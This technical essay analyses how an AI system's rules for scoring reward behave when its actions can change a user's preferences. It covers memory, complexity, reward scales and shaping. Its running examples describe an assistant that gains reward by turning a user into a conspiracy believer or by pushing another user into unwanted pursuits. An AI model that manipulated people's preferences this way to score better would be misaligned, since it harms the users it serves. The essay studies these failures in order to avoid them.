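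Random changes cause a further difficulty. Suppose a man is equally likely to want tea or coffee each morning, the system can see which he wants, and bringing the right drink earns 1 point. Under real-time reward, the system looks at him and earns 1 point every morning. The natural-shifts formula averages over both preferences he might have had, so either drink is worth half a point and the system has no reason to look.

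Myopic reward is meant to stop a system from exploiting its effect on future rewards by making it ignore the future. This protects natural Bob but not influenced Bob, and it doesn't prevent clickbait. Ignoring the future also makes the system less useful. When a coffee machine is clogged, descaling it loses 1 point now and brewing loses nothing, so a myopic system keeps brewing and never earns another point.

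Privileged reward suits a designer who is confident that one reward function is correct, even if the person could never come to have it. Carroll and colleagues place two philosophical ideals under this rule: judging by what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, and judging by the reactions of a fully informed, impartial observer. They see nothing wrong with the rule if the chosen reward function leads to good behaviour, but the rule doesn't specify how to choose that function.

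Even a good choice of θ* doesn't guarantee that the person will keep that reward function. If the designer chooses ambitious Derek's reward function as θ*, the assistant turns him into unhappy Derek, just as it does under initial reward. The system leaves Bob alone if the designer chooses θ* = N, but converts him at the first step if the designer chooses θ* = I.

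## How much the state must remember, and what that costs

Under real-time reward, Bob's current reward parameter is enough to score the current step. Scoring under initial reward also requires the parameter he started with, and under final reward the first step can't be scored until the last one is over. An MDP assigns each step's reward immediately, so an engineer who wants one of the other rules may have to store some of the past in the state, and a larger state makes the MDP take longer to solve.

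### Storing the whole history

If the state stores the full history, any rule that assigns a utility to each full trajectory reduces to an ordinary MDP, as Carroll and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2. Let ξ be a full trajectory, with every state, reward parameter and action up to and including s_H and θ_H, and let U(ξ) be its utility.

The proof constructs that MDP. Its state at step t is the history so far:

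h_t = (s_0, θ_0, a_0, s_1, θ_1, a_1, …, s_t, θ_t)

Action a_t adds a_t, s_{t+1} and θ_{t+1} to the history with probability T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t). The reward is 0 at every step except the last, where it is U(ξ), the utility of the completed history ξ.

The new problem is Markov because h_t contains everything that the next step could depend on. The rewards along a trajectory add up to U(ξ), since all but one are 0. Every policy therefore has the same expected total in both problems, as in the construction with (s, θ), so the same policies are best.

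In Carroll and colleagues' printed proof, the system receives U when it takes its last action, and U is computed from a record that stops there. The final reward depends on θ_H, which comes after that action, so the version above gives U once the last transition is complete.

The theorem covers rules that score each trajectory and average the scores. It doesn't cover constrained real-time reward or ParetoUD, because these restrict which policies the system may use.

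Bob's history is just the list of past actions, since they determine his reward parameters. Suppose the horizon is three steps, the rule is final reward, and the system is about to take its last action.

| First two actions | Bob is now at | Total if the system does nothing | Total if it influences him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, nothing | N | **30** | −100 |
| Influence, nothing | N | −80 | **100** |
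| Nothing, influence | I | −80 | **100** |
| Influence, influence | I | −190 | **300** |

In the first two rows, Bob is at N with one step left. If the system has never influenced him, it should leave him alone. If it influenced him at the first step, R_N gives −100 for that step and R_I gives 100, so the system gains by influencing him again to make R_I the function used. The best action therefore depends on what the system did earlier, as well as on Bob's present reward parameter and the step number.

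A system that starts with natural Bob and follows the best plan influences him at every step, so it never reaches either of those rows and can follow the plan without memory. It can no longer do this when chance can lead to the same point by different routes.

### A coin toss that the system has to remember

A woman starts Saturday as a music lover, with a reward function R_A that gives 5 points for a concert and 0 for a football match. A football fan's reward function, R_B, gives 0 for the concert and 5 for the match. In the morning, a fair coin decides which of the two she attends. She comes home still holding R_A, and her situation is the same whichever way the coin fell. In the evening, an assistant chooses between a film that leaves her with R_A and one that changes her reward function to R_B. Nothing after the morning's outing earns points under either function.

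Final reward scores the outing by her taste at the end of the day. An assistant that remembers the coin flip shows the music film after a concert and the football film after a match, and earns 5 points every time.

An assistant that knows only s, θ and t can't tell the two cases apart. If it shows the music film with probability q, it earns on average

½ × 5q + ½ × 5(1 − q) = 2.5

whatever q is. So no policy of the form π(s, θ, t) earns more than half of what is possible. Carroll and colleagues write the optimal policies of finite-horizon DR-MDPs in this form, which is right for real-time reward but too narrow for final reward.

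No reward function on the pair (s, θ) can fix this. Every finite-horizon MDP has an optimal policy that uses only its state and the step number. If the state is (s, θ), that policy gets 2.5 points of final reward, so it isn't optimal for the original problem. The state must also include some information about the coin. The assistant uses that information to make the woman glad of whatever has already happened to her, which raises final reward.

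### What each rule needs

Carroll and colleagues note that real-time reward needs only (s, θ) and leave a general analysis of the other rules to future work. The derivations here are not in their paper but follow from the definitions of the rules.

Let m_t be whatever the state holds besides s_t and θ_t. It is sufficient if two conditions hold. First, the system can compute m_{t+1} from only the current enlarged state and the latest transition. Second, the engineer can define a reward for each step, using only the enlarged states and the action, so that every policy's expected total reward equals its expected U(ξ). The proof is then the same as for Theorem 2, with m_t in place of the full history.

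Privileged reward needs no extra memory because θ* is a constant. The present θ stays in the state only because it helps predict what happens next. Bob's next parameter depends only on the action, so under privileged reward the system could drop his θ from the state and still find the best policy. Myopic reward also needs only (s, θ), since it compares only the points at the present step.

The initial-reward objective adds θ_0, the person's starting parameter, to the state, where it never changes. If the system serves one person whose θ_0 is known, the engineer can instead write it into the reward function as a constant. The state has to hold θ_0 when one policy serves many people who start with different parameters. If the system overwrites θ_0 at every step with the person's current θ, it becomes the replanning assistant that first pushed Derek into poetry and then let him stop.

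Natural-shifts reward needs the step number and the weights p_t(θ), which the engineer can compute in advance. Let d_t(s, θ) be the probability of the pair (s, θ) at step t under inaction. Then

d_{t+1}(s′, θ′) = Σ_{s, θ} d_t(s, θ) T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, do nothing)

and p_t(θ) is the sum of d_t(s, θ) over all s. If people start from different pairs (s_0, θ_0), they have different weights, and the state must also record where each person started.

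Final reward needs a running total for every reward parameter that the person could hold at the end:

G_t(θ) = R_θ(s_0, a_0, s_1) + … + R_θ(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, s_t)

The system updates all the totals after each transition and receives no reward until the last step, when it receives G_H(θ_H). On the Saturday above, the totals after the outing are (5, 0) or (0, 5), and the assistant uses them to decide which film to show.

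One of these totals is unnecessary. The engineer can choose any parameter, say A, give reward R_A at every step, and store only each other total minus A's. The last step then also gives the difference for θ_H, so the rewards add up to G_H(A) + [G_H(θ_H) − G_H(A)] = G_H(θ_H). For Bob, this leaves one number, R_I's total minus R_N's. It rises by 200 with each influence and falls by 110 with each step of doing nothing, so a count of past influences and the step number are enough to compute it.

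If θ drifts by itself, unaffected by actions or by the outside state, final reward needs no totals at all. Let q_{t+1}(θ | θ_{t+1}) be the probability that someone who holds θ_{t+1} after step t will hold θ at the end. The engineer can compute these probabilities in advance and pay

Σ_θ q_{t+1}(θ | θ_{t+1}) R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

at step t. On average these payments add up to final reward, and they depend only on the transition and the step number. In the meal example, the service knows from the start that the man will end up a vegetarian, so it can score each week at once by the vegetarian's reward function. The running totals become necessary when the system can still affect which reward function will count after some of the points are already fixed.

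Similar results exist for a single reward function. In *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, Lepel and Barakat (2024) study agents that weigh gains, losses and probabilities unevenly, as people do. They prove that for any objective that depends only on the distribution of the total reward, an agent needs only the present state, the step number and the reward so far to do as well as it could with the full history.

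Sometimes the state doesn't even need to include the reward so far. Lepel and Barakat cite an earlier result that, when the objective is the average of a continuous, increasing function of the total reward, policies that ignore the running total are always good enough only if the function is linear or exponential. With an exponential, e^{c(x+y)} = e^{cx} × e^{cy}, where x is the points already collected and y is the points still to come, so x multiplies the value of every option by the same factor and can't change their ranking. Final reward lacks this property, because which past points count depends on the last θ.

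In a simpler example from *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2020), a robot earns a reward for bringing coffee only if someone has ordered it and not yet received it. If the state doesn't record open orders, the robot may learn to make coffee all the time or never. Adding one yes-or-no variable to the state solves the problem. The paper covers rewards that can be tracked by a finite automaton, a device that has a fixed number of memory states and moves between them as events occur. Its algorithms learn the automaton from rewarded and unrewarded runs, and Gaon and Brafman prove that one version reaches an optimal policy in the limit. A finite automaton can also track running totals of whole-number rewards over a fixed horizon, but it usually needs many more memory states.

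### How large the state becomes

Take a problem with 10 states, 3 reward parameters, 4 actions and 20 steps, in which every reward function gives 0 or 1 point for each transition.

| Rule | Memory besides (s, θ) | Number of enlarged states |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time, privileged, myopic | None | 30 |
| Initial | θ_0 | 90 |
| Natural-shifts, with a known start | Step number | 600 |
| Final | A running total for each θ | At most 277,830 |
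| Any U(ξ) | Full history | About 4 × 10⁴¹ |

Only the natural-shifts row includes the step number, because the reward there depends on it throughout. A finite-horizon solver also tracks the step under the other rules.

Under final reward, each total lies between 0 and 20, so three totals have at most 21³ = 9,261 combinations, which gives at most 30 × 9,261 = 277,830 states. Storing two differences instead of three totals reduces this limit to 37,830. The number of full histories grows much faster. From a known start, each step can end in 4 × 10 × 3 = 120 ways, so there are 120²⁰ histories after 20 steps. A computer that processed a billion billion of them per second would need about 12 quadrillion years.

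A table of running totals stays small only if the rewards are small whole numbers and there are few reward parameters. If each transition can earn any whole number of points from 0 to 100, each total has 2,001 possible values, and the bound rises from 277,830 to about 240 billion. Each additional reward parameter multiplies the number of combinations of totals by 21 in the original example and by 2,001 in this one.

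A problem may need less memory than its enlarged state holds. Derman, Dalal and Mannor (2021), in *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies*, study systems whose actions take effect m steps after the system chooses them. The usual remedy adds the m pending actions to the state, which multiplies the number of states by the number of actions raised to the power m. They prove that a policy using only the original state and the step number can do just as well, although finding the best such policy efficiently remains an open problem in general. The Saturday example shows that the same shortcut doesn't work for final reward, since the coin's result can't be inferred from the step number.

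### The time it takes to solve

A problem is solvable in polynomial time if the number of operations needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. MDPs meet this standard when the input lists every state and transition. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, add that MDPs are among the hardest problems in this class, so dividing the work among many processors is unlikely to speed it up greatly. But many processors working in parallel can solve MDPs without chance, like Bob's, very fast.

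In the 20-step problem, the backwards calculation has one term at each step for every combination of an enlarged state, one of 4 actions and one of 30 possible next pairs (s, θ). That makes 72,000 terms in total with real-time reward, and at most 667 million with final reward and three running totals, which an ordinary computer can still handle.

The guarantee applies to the enlarged model, which can be exponentially larger than the engineer's original problem. This can also happen with real-time reward. If θ consists of thirty yes-or-no opinions, it has more than a billion possible values, even before the system stores any history. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* explains that when the description of the system is very compact, no method can compute the optimal policy in time polynomial in the length of that description.

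### Final reward can be hard with only two reward functions

Final reward can be hard to compute even when the list of states and transitions is short. The argument relies on a result from *The Odds of Staying on Budget* (Haase and Kiefer, 2014), which studies the problem of deciding whether the total cost of a process's transitions stays within a budget with at least a given probability. Finding the lowest average cost is easy, because past costs don't affect the best continuation. They do affect it when the goal is to stay within a budget, since someone who has spent most of the budget should act differently from someone who hasn't.

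Haase and Kiefer prove that the budget question is PP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in the class PP, even if the process has no loops and offers no choices. A yes-or-no problem is in PP if some fast randomised program outputs yes with probability at least one half exactly when the answer is yes. PP includes NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A polynomial-time method for the budget question would therefore prove that P = NP, which most computer scientists consider false.

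Their result also holds for final reward, though the argument for this isn't in their paper. It starts with one of their processes without loops or choices, whose random total cost W is a whole number. We turn this process into a DR-MDP in which R_A gives points equal to the cost of each transition, while R_B gives a fixed whole number K at the first step and nothing afterwards. The person holds A until the last step, when the system chooses whether she ends with A or B. The system picks whichever has the larger total, so the best expected final reward is E[max(W, K)].

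Now raise K by 1. In runs where W is larger than K, the maximum stays the same. In all other runs it rises by exactly 1. Therefore

E[max(W, K + 1)] − E[max(W, K)] = P(W ≤ K)

Computing the best value of final reward twice and subtracting gives the probability that the process stays within a budget of K. Computing the best value is therefore PP-hard, even with two reward parameters and a single decision.

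For example, suppose three fair coins decide separately whether to add 3, 5 and 6 points to W. The eight possible totals are 0, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11 and 14. The best expected value is 8.75 when K is 7 and 9.25 when K is 8. The difference, one half, is the fraction of totals that are no larger than 7. With fifty coins and large, irregular amounts, the same subtraction would give the number of combinations, out of about 10¹⁵, that have totals no larger than a given limit.

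The system's last decision in this example is easy because it only has to compare W with K, but an earlier decision can be hard. Suppose the system can refuse the whole process at the start and take a guaranteed v points under both reward functions. To choose correctly, it has to know whether E[max(W, K)] is larger than v, and correct answers for different values of v could be used to determine the expectation exactly.

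Under real-time reward, the same states, transitions and reward functions give an ordinary MDP on (s, θ), solvable in polynomial time, so the difficulty comes from the evaluation rule. It also depends on large rewards, because the table of running totals stays manageable when rewards are small whole numbers and the number of reward parameters is fixed. The difficulty concerns exact answers, since simulating the coins many times and averaging the results can give a good estimate of E[max(W, K)].

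Haase and Kiefer prove a stronger result for loop-free processes with choices. There the budget question is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The subtraction above doesn't transfer that result, because the best policies for K and K + 1 may differ, and the difference between their values is then not the probability that a single policy stays within budget.

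### When the system can't see θ

So far, the system could observe the person's reward parameter, θ. If it must instead infer θ from clicks, answers and purchases, the problem becomes a partially observable MDP, in which part of the state is hidden.

The usual solution replaces the hidden variable with a belief b(θ), the probability of each reward parameter given everything the system has seen. Suppose the system sees s but not θ, and after an action it receives some evidence o, such as a click, with probability O(o | s′, θ′). It then updates its belief by

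b′(θ′) ∝ O(o | s′, θ′) Σ_θ T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) b(θ)

where ∝ means that the system rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The pair (s, b) is again Markov, and under real-time reward the expected points for a step depend only on this pair and the action. But a belief can take infinitely many values, so the solver can no longer list every possible state in advance.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis show that this version is PSPACE-complete, while the version without hidden variables takes only polynomial time. Limiting the system to policies with a short description helps only partly. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that calculating the expected reward of one such policy is PP-complete, and that finding the best one is complete for NP^PP, the class of NP-type searches in which each check may use the answer to a PP problem. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average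 Rewards* reports a result by Madani and colleagues that, under the main criteria for partially observable problems, no algorithm can always decide whether a good enough policy exists. These are worst-case results, and problems as small as Bob's remain easy.

Suppose the system assigns probability b to Bob being at I, and one step remains. Doing nothing earns 10(1 − b) − 100b = 10 − 110b points of real-time reward on average, and influencing him earns −100(1 − b) + 100b = 200b − 100. Influencing him is better when b exceeds 11/31, or about 35%. With two steps left, the threshold falls to about 6.5%, because influencing him now also lets the system earn 100 points at the second step. With three or more steps left, the system influences him whatever the value of b. Its uncertainty lasts only one step, because its action then determines his parameter.

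When preferences are hidden, a system can also have a new reason to influence them. Suppose the system can't see whether the man in the earlier example wants tea or coffee each morning. Either drink then earns half a point on average. If the system could make him want coffee every day, it would earn 1 point every morning, a gain of half a point a day. A system that could see his preference would gain nothing by changing it, because he gives the same number of points for the right drink whether he wants tea or coffee.

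When θ is hidden, the other rules require the system to track different things. Under final reward, a system that sees s and knows the whole family R_θ can still keep an exact running total for each θ, because each total depends only on the visible transitions. It is uncertain only about which total will count. Under initial reward, the system needs a joint belief about θ_0 and the present θ, since a click today can also be evidence about what the person wanted at the start. With three possible values of θ, this joint belief has nine probabilities instead of three.

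### Learning how θ moves

All these calculations assume that someone knows the transition function T and the reward functions R_θ. Carroll and colleagues outline how an engineer might learn them from a large group of people. The engineer would group the people by their present reward parameter, apply a reward-learning technique to each group to estimate its R_θ, and then estimate T from records of how people's situations and parameters changed under different actions.

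The procedure depends on several strong assumptions. Different people must be able to share a reward parameter θ, and their parameters must change in the same way under the same conditions. The group must include people with every relevant θ, and the records must cover every kind of transition and show which θ each person held at each step. The closest work that Carroll and colleagues know of is an earlier study by Carroll and others, which inferred θ from each simulated user's history but assumed a known relation between θ and the reward function.

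The sorting step is a weak point because the engineer needs to know which people share a θ before learning the reward function that θ stands for. If she sorts them by their answers to a reward survey, survey errors affect both the groups and the reward functions. If she sorts them by age, mood or some other visible trait, people in the same group may still evaluate the same transition differently.

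Even the small problem with 10 states needs a lot of data. It has 120 combinations of state, reward parameter and action, each with a probability for each of the 30 possible next pairs of state and reward parameter, or 3,600 in all. The three reward functions together have 1,200 entries. The records must also include harmful actions. To estimate how often conspiracy content converts people like natural Bob, someone must have shown it to such people or found a convincing substitute for that experiment.

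New data will change the estimates, and each change may require recomputing much of the solution. In *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, Papadimitriou and Peng (2023) study the smallest possible revision, which moves some probability from one next state to another for a single action in a single state. They prove that in the worst case, even keeping a good approximation of the best value up to date takes time per revision nearly proportional to the number of states times actions times steps. The proof assumes the strong exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about logic problems that is stronger than P ≠ NP. Adding a new action without changing any existing one takes much less computation.

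For real-time reward in the 20-step problem, that product is only 2,400, but with three running totals it is about 22 million. A single correction to how θ moves must also be made in many places in the enlarged model, because each original combination of state and parameter has up to 9,261 copies, one for each set of totals. An engineer who uses final reward and keeps learning about her users therefore has extra work each time she updates the model.

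### Points from a person who isn't there yet

Running totals also affect what the system needs after training. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, Vamplew and Foale point out that an ordinary agent can stop receiving rewards once it has learned a fixed policy. For example, engineers can use motion-capture sensors and thermal cameras to measure how well a robot folds clothes during training, then deploy the robot without them. If the policy depends on the reward collected so far, the robot needs that equipment, or a substitute, for as long as it is in use.

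Their example resembles the woman's Saturday. An agent with two objectives first receives 4 points toward one of them, with each equally likely. It can then add 4 points to either objective, and its score is the smaller of the two totals. An agent that can base its choice on the first reward always scores 4, while one that can't scores 2 on average.

Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to predict the missing rewards, and show that using such a model changes which policy is best. In an extended version of the example, the agent can also choose a safe route that earns 3 points for each objective. A reward model trained on the random first step predicts the average, 2 points for each objective. An agent trained with the real rewards and deployed with this model still takes the risky route and scores 2 on average. An agent trained with the model from the start takes the safe route and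 scores 3. So they recommend training with the reward model if the real rewards won't be available after deployment.

Under final reward, each θ acts like a separate objective with its own running total. When the woman comes home from the match, she is still a music lover, and she can tell the assistant that the match was worth 0 points to her. The assistant also needs to know what the match would be worth to her as a football fan. She doesn't currently have that reward function, so she can only guess, and the assistant has to rely on her guess or on a model built from other people's ratings.

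A perfect model would be enough to track the point totals. In a DR-MDP, R_θ gives a fixed number of points for each transition, so a system that sees the transition can look up the points without asking anyone. In Vamplew and Foale's example, by contrast, the same transition can earn different rewards, and even a perfect model can't determine which reward occurred. For Bob, the system doesn't need to look up points, because a count of past influences carries the same information as the totals.

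Real models have errors, which accumulate in the running totals. If a model overrates every step by a quarter of a point for one reward parameter, that parameter's total is 5 points too high after 20 steps, which equals the difference between the concert and the match. The system could then change the person's reward parameter to that one because of the inflated total, only to find that she did not enjoy the past 20 steps as predicted.

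Real-time reward doesn't have this problem after training. The policy needs the person's present θ, which may be hard to infer, but it doesn't need to know how many points anyone has given. The only other thing it needs under initial reward is θ_0, which an engineer can try to measure while the person still holds it. Under final reward, the system has to estimate how influenced Bob would rate the first step before it decides whether to convert him, because he can give that rating only after the system converts him.

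## Making the rewards of different times comparable

Suppose natural Bob and influenced Bob could both rate every step without error. Real-time reward would still add natural Bob's points to influenced Bob's, and final reward would still compare a total in natural Bob's points with a total in influenced Bob's. Both rules require the two sets of points to have the same unit, so that one more point is worth the same under R_N and R_I, and the same zero, so that 0 points marks the same level of value under both. We can't tell from Bob's choices at N and at I whether either condition holds.

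### What choices reveal

The standard way to measure how strongly someone wants things is to see which gambles he accepts. Pettigrew (2018) credits this method to Ramsey and to von Neumann and Morgenstern in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a draft of his 2019 book about people whose values change. The measurer picks any number for the person's worst outcome and any larger number for his best. For every other outcome, she finds the gamble between best and worst that he likes exactly as much as that outcome.

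Suppose influenced Bob is indifferent between sports news for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of conspiracy content and a 40% chance of nothing. If conspiracy content is worth 100 and nothing is worth −100, sports news is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20. If the measurer had chosen 10 and −10 instead, sports news would be worth 2, and the scale would predict the same choices.

So influenced Bob's choices determine R_I only up to a positive multiplier and an added constant, and the same is true of natural Bob's choices and R_N. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* describes the same problem in comparing different people. One person's preferences may show which outcome is better for him, but they don't seem to provide a basis for comparing his well-being with someone else's.

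With a single reward function and a fixed number of steps, the choice of scale and zero point doesn't affect how policies rank. Doubling every reward doubles every policy's total, and adding 5 points to every step raises every total equally. In a DR-MDP, an engineer can double one reward function and leave the others alone, which can change the ranking.

### Rescaling influenced Bob's points

Multiply R_I by a positive number c. Influenced Bob now gives 100c points to influence and −100c to doing nothing, so he still prefers influence, and natural Bob's points don't change. Under real-time reward, starting from N, always influencing him earns −100 + 100c(H − 1) over H steps, and never influencing him earns 10H. Influence wins only if c is above 0.1 and

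H > (100 + 100c) / (100c − 10)

The last column below covers the discounted version without a last step, where influence wins if β exceeds 110/(100 + 100c).

| c | Influenced Bob's points for influence | Shortest run in which influence wins | β above which influence wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 2 steps | 0.10 |
| 1 | 100 | 3 steps | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 4 steps | 0.73 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 13 steps | 0.92 |
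| 0.11 | 11 | 112 steps | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 10 | Never | Never |

At c = 0.1, a step of influence is worth 10 points to influenced Bob, the same as a step of doing nothing is worth to natural Bob, so the system never recovers the 100 points it loses by converting him. With smaller values of c, the system can gain by converting him back. At c = 0.05, if Bob is at I with more than three steps left, the best policy is to stop influencing him, which loses 5 points at first but then earns 10 points a step from natural Bob. The same choices by Bob are consistent with every row of the table.

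Adding a constant k to R_I can also reverse the result. Over three steps, always influencing Bob earns −100 + 2(100 + k) = 100 + 2k, compared with 30 for never influencing him. If k is −40, always influencing him earns only 20, so the system leaves natural Bob alone, even though influenced Bob still prefers influence to doing nothing by 200 points (60 versus −140). Over two steps, the system originally left natural Bob alone, but any k above 20 makes it influence him.

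Final reward is just as sensitive. Always influencing Bob earns 100cH under the rescaled R_I, and never influencing him earns 10H under R_N, so influence wins if c is above 0.1 and loses if c is below it, whatever the horizon H. If the engineer instead adds a constant k to R_I, the threshold is k = −90.

### Which rules need a common scale

Carroll and colleagues don't classify their evaluation rules by what they require of the reward scale, but the classification follows from the rules' definitions. A rule needs no common scale if its best policies never change when we replace every R_θ with a_θR_θ + b_θ, where a_θ is positive and both a_θ and b_θ may vary with θ.

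| Rule | Needs a common unit | Needs a common zero |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | No | No |
| Privileged | No | No |
| Myopic | No | No |
| ParetoUD | No | No |
| Natural-shifts | Yes | No |
| Constrained real-time | Yes | No |
| Real-time | Yes | Yes |
| Final | Yes | Yes |

Under initial and privileged reward, one reward function scores the whole run, so the replacement stretches and shifts every policy's total in the same way. A myopic system compares actions at a single step and scores them all with the same θ.

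ParetoUD, a rule that Carroll and colleagues propose, compares whole policies under one θ at a time. They call a policy unambiguously desirable if it scores at least as well as the inaction policy under every R_θ. The system must pick one of these policies, and no other policy among them may score at least as well as the chosen one under every R_θ and better under at least one. In Bob's case, each step of influence lowers the score under R_N by 110 points, so only inaction passes, whatever the scale of R_I. In other cases, several policies may meet both conditions, and the rule gives no way to choose between them. An engineer who breaks the tie by adding up points across reward functions needs a common scale.

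Natural-shifts reward weights each R_θ by the probability that the person would have held θ without the system. Adding a constant b_θ to each R_θ therefore adds the same amount, Σ_t Σ_θ p_t(θ) b_θ, to the value of every policy. Constrained real-time reward maximises real-time reward only over policies that leave the probability of every sequence of θ as it would be under inaction. The constants depend only on that sequence, so they add the same amount to the value of every permitted policy.

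The multipliers can still change the best policy under these two rules. Suppose the meal service, whose customer turns vegetarian in the second week, can afford one special dinner. The dinner is worth 3 points to him in the first week and 2 in the second, so the service should serve it in the first. If the service doubles his points as a vegetarian, the dinner is worth 4 in the second week, and the service should wait. Adding 100 points to every week he spends as a vegetarian doesn't change which week is best, because he spends the same weeks as a vegetarian either way.

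For both real-time reward and final reward, the reward functions for different values of θ need a common zero, because the system's actions can determine which θ is used for scoring, and therefore which additive constants enter the total.

If the system can't see θ, even myopic reward requires a common unit. With one step left, a system that assigns probability b to Bob being at I should influence him if b exceeds 110/(110 + 200c). This threshold is about 35% at c = 1, as before, and about 73% at c = 0.2. The constants still cancel, since each applies with the same probability under both actions.

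### Shaping each reward function separately

Engineers often add extra rewards during training to guide a program towards its goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, identify a kind of extra reward that never changes the best policy. The engineer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Without discounting, γ is 1, and the extra rewards along a run add up to Φ(s_H) − Φ(s_0), because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus. If all final states have the same potential, every policy gets the same extra amount. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain the idea through cycles: a program that returns to where it started must gain nothing from the extra rewards, or it could go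 round forever to collect them.

Potentials work like heights on a map, where the climbs and descents of a round trip cancel. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) makes this comparison exact by treating shaping as a gradient. Ng and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the MDP, no other added reward is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies.

The cancellation fails when each R_θ has its own potential and θ changes during the run. Suppose a woman walks between her home and a park. R_A gives 5 extra points for arriving at the park and takes 5 away for leaving it, while R_B gives nothing for either. A round trip earns no extra points if the same reward function applies throughout. But if an assistant can switch her to R_A before she sets out and to R_B before she goes home, each round trip earns 5 extra points of real-time reward, because she gains the points for arriving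 and doesn't lose them for leaving.

In general, whenever the parameter changes from θ to θ′ while the world is in state s, real-time reward keeps a remainder of

Φ_θ(s) − Φ_θ′(s)

Ng and colleagues' theorem still holds for the ordinary MDP on pairs (s, θ), but the potential has to be a function Φ(s, θ) of the whole pair. The extra reward would then subtract 5 points when the woman changes from A to B at the park. An engineer who shapes R_A and R_B separately omits this subtraction.

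Bob has only one external state, but his potentials can vary with time. According to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping*, Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem to such potentials in 2012. Suppose an engineer adds 100 points to R_I at the first of three steps and subtracts 100 at the second, whatever the system does. Under R_I alone, the two changes cancel for every policy. Under real-time reward, the system doesn't get the extra 100 points because Bob is at N for the first step, but it loses 100 points at the second if it converts him. Always influencing him now earns −100 + 0 + 100 = 0, compared with 30 for never influencing him.

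Engineers can introduce such differences without meaning to. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) studies how much of a person's reward function remains undetermined given data about him, and which of the remaining differences affect the best policy. A difference that is harmless in R_N or R_I alone may matter once a system adds the two.

Separate shaping doesn't affect initial reward, privileged reward or ParetoUD if every potential is zero at the end of the run. Final reward is still vulnerable, because the term −Φ_{θ_H}(s_0) remains and shifts the zero point by a different amount for each final θ. Myopic reward is immune to rescaling but vulnerable to shaping, even with one fixed reward function, because the extra points cancel at a step beyond the system's horizon.

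### The case for adding the points anyway

A defender of real-time reward can answer that these results concern arbitrary numbers, but the right numbers aren't arbitrary. Suppose the points measure how well Bob's life goes at each step, on a single scale that is valid at both N and I. Then conversion gives him one bad step and makes every later step ten times as good as it would have been. Leaving him alone would give him a worse life because of an objection he would soon stop having. If the points are true and comparable measures of welfare, and the welfare of a run is the sum over its steps, the system should convert him.

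Carroll and colleagues reply in an appendix that this defence requires both additivity over time and comparability between a person's selves at different times, and that philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions. They accept additivity for their own analysis, since all their rules add up rewards, but take no position on comparability. Even if both assumptions hold in principle, the learned rewards would have to be accurate enough for the comparison to make sense.

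The reply does not refute the defender's conditional claim, but it casts doubt on whether anyone could know that its condition is met. How much this matters depends on the horizon. Over three steps, influencing Bob is no longer optimal if the true c is 0.65 instead of 1, and a survey of someone's feelings could easily be off by that much. Over 100 steps, influencing him remains optimal unless the learning technique overstates influenced Bob's points ninefold. So if the defender is right about what the points mean, a system that plans far ahead would still influence natural Bob despite moderate errors in the unit.

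It is harder to defend treating the points as a measure of how well Bob's life is going, because θ includes beliefs and moods. Influenced Bob's 100 points may instead reflect how firmly he believes in the conspiracy.

In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist doubts that changing preferences can supply a stable measure of welfare. His example is someone who would prefer to be unmarried if she married, and married if she didn't. He argues that a theory risks contradicting itself if it uses a person's preferences to determine which of two lives is better for her and her desires to determine whether a life is good for her. A defender can avoid this problem by measuring welfare by something other than preferences, but then can't obtain the points from preference data.

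Another argument for real-time reward is that natural Bob's points must be wrong if they fail to prevent a conversion he abhors. On this view, his penalty for influence should grow with the horizon. Over ten steps, a penalty of 801 points would be enough, because always influencing him would earn −801 + 900 = 99, below the 100 for leaving him alone. Carroll and colleagues call this strategic voting, since natural Bob would be choosing his number to defeat influenced Bob's. Influenced Bob could respond by raising his points for influence from 100 to 101, which would bring the total to 108. Natural Bob would then need a penalty of 810, and the two could keep raising their numbers indefinitely.

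Natural Bob's objection could also be made larger using R_N's own values. R_N gives −100 to every step of influence, including those he would enjoy as influenced Bob, so his full objection to ten steps is −1,000. If all of it were entered at the first step, influence would lose, with a total of −100 against 100. But this counts natural Bob's opinion of steps he lives through at I, which real-time reward excludes by design. Someone who wants that opinion to count should choose another evaluation rule instead of adjusting the points.

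### Proposals for a common scale

Pettigrew needs a common scale for his theory, in which a person chooses by a weighted average of the utilities of her different selves. His example is Aneri, who can join the police or become a conservation officer. The police job is worth 3 to her now but would be worth 10 to the more conformist person it would turn her into. The conservation job is worth 5 and would leave her values as they are. If her present self has weight α and her future self 1 − α, she should join the police when 3α + 10(1 − α) is greater than 5, so when α is below 5/7. If the police officer's 10 becomes a 5 on another scale, she should not join for any positive α.

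The economist John Harsanyi proposed *empathetic preferences* for comparing different people. One person imagines being each of the others and ranks pairs such as "being Ben with this outcome" and "being Camille with that one". Her choices between gambles over these pairs put Ben and Camille on the same scale. To use this method, Bob would have to say whether he would rather be natural Bob left alone or influenced Bob watching conspiracy videos. Pettigrew objects that people find it hardest to imagine a future self when the decision matters most, and the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that for some experiences they can't do it at all. Bob's answer might also depend on whether he gives it at N or at I.

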